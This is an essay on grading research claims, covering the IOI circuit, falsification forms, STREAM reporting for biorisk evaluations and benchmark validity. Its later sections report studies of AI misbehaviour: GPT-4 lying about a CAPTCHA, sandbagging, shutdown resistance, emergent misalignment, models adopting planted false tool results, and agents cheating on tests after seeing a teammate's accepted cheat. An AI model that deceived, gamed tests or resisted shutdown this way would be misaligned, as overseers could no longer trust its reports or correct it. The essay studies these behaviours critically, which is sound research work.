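Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* grades the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small on 27 criteria. The site relies on other people's papers, so each grade needs checking against the findings of Wang and colleagues and later researchers.

The most serious error concerns necessity and sufficiency. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give a formula for each:

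necessity = 1 − (score with the components removed) / (score of the full model)

sufficiency = (score with everything else removed) / (score of the full model)

Sufficiency and necessity can differ completely. If a model contains two identical mechanisms and either can perform the task alone, each has a sufficiency of 1 and a necessity of 0. For the IOI circuit, sufficiency is 3.10/3.56, or 87%. The case study also uses 87% for how far performance drops when the circuit is removed, but the sufficiency test doesn't measure that drop. Other heads might take over, as the Backup Name Movers do when the three main Name Movers are removed, which is why those three have a necessity of only 0.05.

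Every row in the table below has the same scope (GPT-2 small on template sentences with two names) and the same artifact (the released code). There was no registered plan, so the kill condition and deviations columns would be empty. "Resample ablation" means replacing activations with those from another prompt.

| Claim | Result | Verdict in the case study and related pages | Verdict after checking |
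|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity: the model needs these heads | Removing the three Name Movers costs 5%. Replacing the S-Inhibition heads' outputs with those from sentences where the names have swapped roles moves the score from 3.55 to −3.16 | Pass, depending on the ablation | Partly supported: the answer depends on what the S-Inhibition heads write, but other heads can replace the Name Movers |
| Sufficiency under mean ablation | The circuit alone keeps 87% of the score | Pass, depending on the ablation | Supported as an average over these templates |
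| Sufficiency under resample ablation | Scores tended to fall, and other choices in the test also changed them | Disconfirmed | Not established |
| Uniqueness: no other set of heads does as well | A circuit with about half as many heads came closer to the full model's score | Weak | Refuted |
| Completeness: the circuit contains everything that matters | After the same heads were removed from both, the circuit and the model differed by up to 3.09 | No entry | Refuted |

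The verdict on resample ablation is too harsh. According to Mechanistic Validity, Miller and colleagues showed that the circuit's sufficiency was an artifact of mean ablation, and the case study puts the score below 50% under other methods. But some of the other choices Miller and colleagues tested raised the score well above 100%. Wang and colleagues obtained their 87% with mean ablation, so a low score under resampling would limit the scope of their claim without contradicting it. Someone would have to claim sufficiency under resampling, with a minimum score, before that claim could be refuted.

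The verdict on uniqueness is too lenient. It rests mainly on the doubtful claim that Méloux and colleagues found alternative IOI circuits that were equally faithful. Their exhaustive search used much smaller networks than GPT-2 small, and the instability they found in language models doesn't prove that several circuits are equally good. The best evidence against uniqueness is the smaller circuit in the original paper, which matched the model's score more closely than the full circuit did. The smaller circuit leaves out the Backup and Negative Name Movers, so it refutes the claim that only this set of 26 heads works, but it doesn't show that the model has a second, different mechanism.

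Some of the site's other errors make the evidence look weaker than it is. The case study describes all the causal evidence as coming from removing components, but the S-Inhibition experiment steered the model to the other name. It also lists other GPT-2 sizes as untested, although Wang and colleagues examined GPT-2 medium and found a partly different arrangement. Another error makes the evidence look stronger. The case study reports that removing head 9.9 alone lowers the score by about 1.2, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of about 0.18 when all three Name Movers are removed.

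The overall verdict is "causally suggestive, approaching mechanistically supported", but the site's own rules don't allow a claim to sit between tiers. The rules also base "mechanistically supported" partly on a reliability check that *Verdict Anatomy* leaves out, so a claim could reach that tier on one page but not on another. The five separate rows are more useful than either label because they show which claim a new experiment would change.

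### Disagreement, box-ticking and missing rows

Careful graders can still disagree. Five developers of the Falsification Assessment Form used it to grade a claim from a survey of 95,545 Chinese students that school bullying results in poor psychological conditions. They agreed on most yes-or-no items but not on whether the hypothesis was clear, or whether the interpretation went beyond what the researchers had tested. They differed on which population the claim covered and whether it was causal. People who had not designed the form would probably disagree more.

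Höfler and colleagues don't mind disagreement between graders, because more graders find more possible problems. That works for a list of concerns, but a verdict needs more agreement, especially if someone will use it to decide whether to rely on a deception probe. One remedy is to have two people grade each row separately and publish both verdicts with their reasons. If they disagree because the claim is ambiguous, the authors can reword it and test the clearer version.

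Forms also encourage people to fill in boxes without doing the work behind them. Lan and colleagues warn that a passed checklist can create a false sense of rigour. In their own demonstration, they used a language model to check whether a written explanation of a toy IOI circuit contained evidence for each of ten guidelines. The explanation passed eight and failed two, which concerned random seeds and ties between components during pruning. But the check covered only the text of the explanation, so an author could pass the guideline on random seeds by adding a sentence about them, whether or not anyone had run them. It is harder to fill a table with empty assurances if every result links to a script that reproduces it.

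People are more likely to answer a long form carelessly. Of the 19 experts who commented on a draft of the Falsification Assessment Form, eight thought it was too long or complex. Its developers then cut the section on data analysis from 13 items to six.

A verdict can also hide a judgement, as with the one "mixed" claim in *The Free-Recipe Limit*. Chen and colleagues predicted that training a model on two skills together would change from harmful to helpful as the trainable part of the model grew. The change appeared, but one side of the comparison had twice as much training data as the other. With equal data, the change disappeared for the pair of skills that had shown it most clearly, and for the other pair it depended on a single weak result. The scorecard lists the change as supported and the explanation, limited capacity, as mixed. But Chen and colleagues concede in the text that the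 data don't meet the burden of proof, so "not supported" would have been a clearer verdict on the explanation. Readers can see this only because the paper reports the results with both unequal and equal data.

Perhaps the greatest weakness is that whoever makes the table chooses the rows. The IOI case study has 27 criteria but no entry for completeness, the test that Wang and colleagues reported their circuit failed. An author could deliberately leave out a failed test in the same way.

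A script can reduce this freedom by creating one row for every registered claim, including those that nobody tested. The scorecard for *The Free-Recipe Limit* lists its two untested claims. The same script should write the totals wherever they appear, so that they match. The paper's abstract gives 18 supported claims and 5 failures, but a later passage gives 16 and 6 "deaths".

Generating rows from the plan doesn't stop a researcher from registering easy predictions. Someone could add 20 claims that were almost certain to pass and then advertise a 90% success rate. Readers should look at how likely each claim was to fail and ignore the overall success rate. Claims that the researcher formulated after seeing the data also need rows, labeled as such.

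Outside graders have less reason to be generous. One of the ten papers Mainen graded described its design as preregistered, and he first rated this as strong protection against choosing analyses after the fact. The registry's timestamps then showed that the researchers had submitted the plan after preparing the manuscript. Mainen lowered the rating to moderate, noting that the plan matched the reported analysis and that there was no sign of misconduct. Even "moderate" seems generous, because a plan submitted that late can't show that the researchers chose the analysis before seeing the results.

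Outsiders make mistakes too. In the same paper, Mainen could not tell whether one claim came from an analysis or from speculation in the discussion, because the web page had only partly loaded. The full text resolved this in the authors' favour. Mainen also reports that the graphs revealed something the text had not emphasized in nine of the ten papers, but gives examples from only seven. Authors should therefore be able to reply to a grade, and the table should keep the original verdict beside the correction.

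### Whether these formats improve research

None of these proposals for grading research claims includes a trial showing that it makes research more reliable. Höfler and colleagues call for large-scale testing of their form, and only five of the 19 experts who commented on it confirmed that they had filled it in. Mainen acknowledges that the claim graphs need external validation and wants the papers' authors to check them. GRADE's wide use in medicine suggests that reviewers find it practical, but doesn't show that it leads to better conclusions.

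The closest evidence comes from Queen and colleagues, who found that AI auditors caught altered claims more reliably when an AI agent's records kept each report beside its code. This suggests that keeping claims next to their evidence makes them easier to check, although the research systems also differed in other ways.

A direct trial of evidence tables would be fairly cheap. The organizers could plant unsupported claims in interpretability papers, then give the same papers to two groups of reviewers, including an evidence table for only one group. They would compare how many planted claims each group found, how many sound claims it wrongly rejected, and how long it took. A conference could also test whether tables change what researchers do by requiring them from a random half of its authors and later rerunning the main experiments from both halves.

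For now, the case for a table depends mostly on how little work it takes. Mainen estimates that a typical paper needs ten to twenty rows and that its authors already know most of what goes in them. A researcher who has registered the claims and kept scripts for the results can copy many of the entries. The verdicts take more thought, particularly when a claim has passed one test and failed another.

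## Applying the same rules to evaluations of model behaviour

Before releasing a new model, AI developers test what it can do and how it tends to behave. They publish the results in a model report, also called a system card. Many reports have claimed that the model is below a risk threshold, for example because it could not help a beginner make a biological weapon. Outside researchers also publish claims about behaviour, such as that models scheme (covertly pursue goals their developers don't want). Errors in such claims can lead to a dangerous release or needless alarm, so evaluators also need to state beforehand which results would change their conclusions.

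### Ability, tendency and internals

A researcher who reports a circuit claims that something is present in a model, whereas a developer who places a model below a capability threshold claims that an ability is absent. A test that misses real effects can deprive the researcher of a finding, but it gives the developer a favourable result. A low score on a test of dangerous knowledge is therefore good evidence that the model lacks that knowledge only if the test would have detected it.

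"The model schemes" is usually a claim about propensity, which is how readily a model does something without being told to. Evidence that a model deceives people when instructed to shows only that it can deceive.

Claims about behaviour can also rest on claims about internals. Suppose a developer reports that a model never cheated during testing, and that a probe found no sign that the model had detected it was being tested. If the probe is wrong, the model may have behaved well only because it detected the tests.

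In *Lessons from a Chimp*, a UK AI Security Institute paper, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticize earlier evidence that models know when someone is evaluating them. Researchers had shown models transcripts and asked whether each came from an evaluation, and the models did better than chance. Summerfield and colleagues object that a network can tell indoor photographs from outdoor ones without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. A probe trained on the same transcripts could likewise be detecting exam-like wording. To check this, the developer could run the probe on real requests worded like test questions. A positive control would use tests that the model has been told are tests.

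Two published deception probes have already failed a check of this kind. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) ran them on honest texts with surface features that often accompany deception, and the probes flagged some of the texts as deceptive.

### What STREAM requires

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It has 28 criteria, each scored as one point, half a point or nothing. To earn half a point on the falsification criterion, the developer must state what evidence could have significantly changed its conclusion about the model's risk. For the full point, it must also state whether it registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party.

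Before testing, the developer in the standard's hypothetical example tells the British and American government AI institutes that it will raise the model's risk level if at least three of five conditions are met. Two of the conditions are that the model beats the average human expert on at least two benchmarks and that it improves beginners' performance by at least 30 percentage points.

As worded, this criterion requires developers to state only *whether* they registered their interpretation, and the accompanying template includes the option "was not". A developer could apparently get full credit by admitting that it had registered nothing.

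A separate criterion covers which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether the developer chose them before the test. Two more of the standard's invented examples show why the plan also has to fix the elicitation (the methods used to draw out a model's best performance). In one, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. In the other, a model averages 47.3% under standard conditions, but 63.7% with better supporting software, more computing and the best of five attempts. If the 60% rule applied to the second test, the developer could clear the model by choosing the standard conditions.

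STREAM grades only the reporting. A developer can get a high score for a clear account of a bad test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

### How developers' reports have scored

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, covering OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave concrete conditions that would have falsified its conclusions. Anthropic had published thresholds for individual benchmarks, but had not published which combinations of results would change its verdict. OpenAI had set indicative thresholds internally.

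The reports varied on other criteria. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude report and 5 of 19 in the Gemini report. All three graders had helped write the standard, but they sent their grades to the companies for comment. The reports predate STREAM, so low scores don't show that developers ignored it.

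An insensitive test can mislead readers about whether a new model has improved. For example, OpenAI used a multiple-choice version of a virology test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. The test's designers later ran a harder version that required selecting every correct option, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at virology.

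Nobody seems to have graded the 2026 model reports against STREAM in the same way. The nearest evidence is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses developers' safety frameworks, the policies that define their thresholds. It found that five leading developers had published fuller frameworks, but these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

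Developers' claims have also changed. Stein-Perlman, who had argued that companies' test results did not support their claims that models lacked dangerous biological capabilities, notes that four leading developers now say their best models might have them. These companies therefore have to show that their safeguards work, and a kill condition for that claim would be an outsider getting dangerous help despite the safeguards. More results from the old benchmarks would not settle whether the safeguards work. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that models quickly reach the top of such benchmarks, and that high scores are a poor guide to real-world risk.

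### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A benchmark has construct validity if its score is good evidence about what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences.

| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
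| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |

The definition was contested in 47.8% of the cases that had one. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. If two benchmarks define it differently, a model can pass one and fail the other without the results contradicting each other.

Format can also distort what a benchmark measures. About a fifth of the benchmarks required answers in a structured format such as JSON, so a model might give the right answer in the wrong format and lose the point. Bean and colleagues recommend testing the formatting skill separately. The sampling of questions can distort results too. Questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so they are a poor test of how a model handles awkward ones.

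These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two experts reviewing the same paper averaged 0.52 after correction for chance. The review covers conference papers from 2018 to 2024, not developers' private tests. Still, the 16% figure concerns something fairly easy to check. Without a measure of uncertainty, nobody can tell whether a model is really below a threshold or scored below it by chance because of the questions used.

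Evaluators can also make claims about construct validity refutable. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws on two requirements from psychology. Scores on different tests of the same ability should correlate, and the pattern of correlations should distinguish that ability from others. If scores on a "harmlessness" benchmark correlated more strongly with general ability than with other harmlessness tests, that would be evidence against the claim that the benchmark measures harmlessness.

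### Scheming research and the apes

In the 1960s and 1970s, several researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs, and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for similar results from a chimpanzee called Nim. He also recorded every session, and the recordings showed that the trainers had been unintentionally prompting the signs. Nim's "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

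Summerfield and colleagues see the same weaknesses in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing controls, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. In one well-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker online and lied to get past a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. In a study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers told models to give wrong answers to certain questions, and the models did, which is consistent with the more ordinary hypothesis that models follow instructions.

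They also suggest a useful control. In some shutdown experiments, a model receives two conflicting instructions, to finish a task and to let itself be shut down. If it sometimes ignores the second, the cause may be the conflict, not a wish to survive. The same conflict could appear in a harmless story about recommending desserts. With invented numbers, a kill condition might read:

> We will run 400 trials with conflicting instructions about shutdown and 400 with equally conflicting instructions about desserts. If the 95% interval for the difference in disobedience rates is entirely below 10 percentage points, we will withdraw the claim that the model resists shutdown in particular.

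People who build such scenarios have a good reply to part of the criticism. If a developer claims that its model always follows its published rules, one clear violation refutes the claim, even in a contrived scenario with no control group. But the violation doesn't show how often the model would break the rules in ordinary use. They also argue that words like "deceive" are unavoidable, because deception means causing a belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Summerfield and colleagues accept such words where an experiment shows that the model kept an accurate picture of the facts while giving a false one. They also concede that models improve so quickly that researchers should sometimes publish before running every control.

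*Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts the criticism that the experiments often lack hypotheses and realistic settings, but still considers the behaviours concerning.

Gupta and colleagues supplied some of the missing baselines for emergent misalignment, in which training a model on narrow, harmful data makes it behave badly much more widely. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unusual data about unpopular artistic tastes, 5.88% of its coherent answers still counted as misaligned. A rate of 6% after harmful training is therefore very little evidence that the harmful content caused the misalignment. Changing the AI judge and the treatment of borderline scores also moved the misalignment rate for the same answers from 3.7% to 12.9%.

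### False claims in tool results

*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tests whether Claude Opus 5 is more likely to adopt an unsupported claim when it arrives as a tool result, the text a program returns after a model requests a lookup. Claude had to give the colour code for an item or abstain, and Bronder planted a wrong code. The paper's three studies have different levels of registration, which Bronder keeps separate.

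| Study | What Bronder fixed in advance | Wrong code adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requests and comparisons, but no rule for success | Tool result 14 of 24, earlier statement by the assistant 0 of 22 |
| 2 | A rule for success | Tool result 7 of 24, earlier statement 0 of 24 (rule met) |
| 3 | A rule for success, with a stronger comparison | Tool result 57 of 60, plain text 60 of 60 (rule not met) |

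In Study 3, Bronder announced both a tool result and a plain-text record beforehand and placed them in the same message. Plain text made Claude adopt the wrong code every time, so a claim doesn't need to arrive as a tool result for Claude to adopt it. But the rule required the tool result to do better than plain text, which was impossible once plain text had reached 100%. Bronder had planned for a rate of 10% with plain text, and a small pilot would probably have exposed the problem. Bronder correctly declines to conclude that the two formats carry equal weight.

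The paper lists what each result does and doesn't justify, along with 20 records of pilots, failures and completed runs. In a separate run, Claude could check the code against a reliable source. It did so in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. The script meant to replay this run failed because Windows and Git used different line endings. Bronder disclosed the failure and recovered the scores from the stored responses, but outsiders can't repeat the recovery because the archive is private.

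### Cheating among agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent wrote code for a problem in which one test expected a wrong answer, so it could pass only by breaking a rule against tailoring code to the tests. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted and 4% among those that saw only honest work.

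Vaid wrote down the design, sample size, main outcome and range of predicted results before each experiment, and dated any amendments. These protocols are in the project's repository and are not yet public, so no one outside the project has confirmed the dates.

The series shows how one registered experiment can test an explanation of another's results. In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated before they had seen any teammate's work. The next experiment traced this to a sentence in the instructions stating that code was accepted if it passed the visible tests. Agents working alone with that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. The sentence therefore explains the cheating better than teamwork does, though Vaid still says that cheating "emerges spontaneously" in teams.

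The scope of the claims also needs care. About 80% of the agents used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating spread on one programming problem, but on a second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The abstract reports the spread without mentioning the second problem.

Vaid also uses a probe to support the idea that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's scale runs from 0, for working alone, to 1, for being told that cheating is allowed. Seeing an accepted cheat scored 0.49, but the same cheat without a label scored 0.35, so most of the rise did not depend on acceptance, and the probe may partly be detecting the cheating code itself. The experiments that changed only the label are better evidence. For example, adding a line saying that an audit had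 reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

### Who decides, which model, and what to keep secret

Developers usually choose their own thresholds, decide how hard to test the model, interpret the scores and profit from the release. Depositing the plan with a government institute, as in STREAM's example, would at least reveal whether the developer later changed a threshold. Some developers prefer to weigh all the evidence together, and Reed and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable while the science is young. They suggest registering an indicative set of results that would be worrying, which the developer may later reinterpret. This is weaker than a kill condition, but the developer would have to publicly explain any change.

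Models also change between the plan and the release. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, ran one set of pre-release tests on the newer of two unfinished versions. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Anthropic ran its final safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the version it released. When final tests can't be run on the released version, the plan could require a short repeat on that version later and specify how large a difference in results would require reconsidering the conclusion.

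Outside researchers may not know that a model has changed. Bronder's rate for tool results fell from 14 of 24 to 7 of 24 in four days, under the same model name. Two reasonable tests, chosen afterwards, gave p-values of 0.080 and 0.021. The provider gave no more specific version number, so Bronder can't tell whether the model changed or the rate fell by chance.

Publishing a full plan can spoil the test, because the questions may end up in the next model's training data. Questions about weapons can also be dangerous to publish. But a developer can publish its thresholds, scoring rules and elicitation methods without the questions. STREAM asks for only one sample question, with hazardous parts removed, and lets developers withhold other sensitive details if an independent body has seen them and vouches for them. A timestamped hash of the question set would later show that nobody had swapped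 the questions, but only someone allowed to read them could judge their quality.
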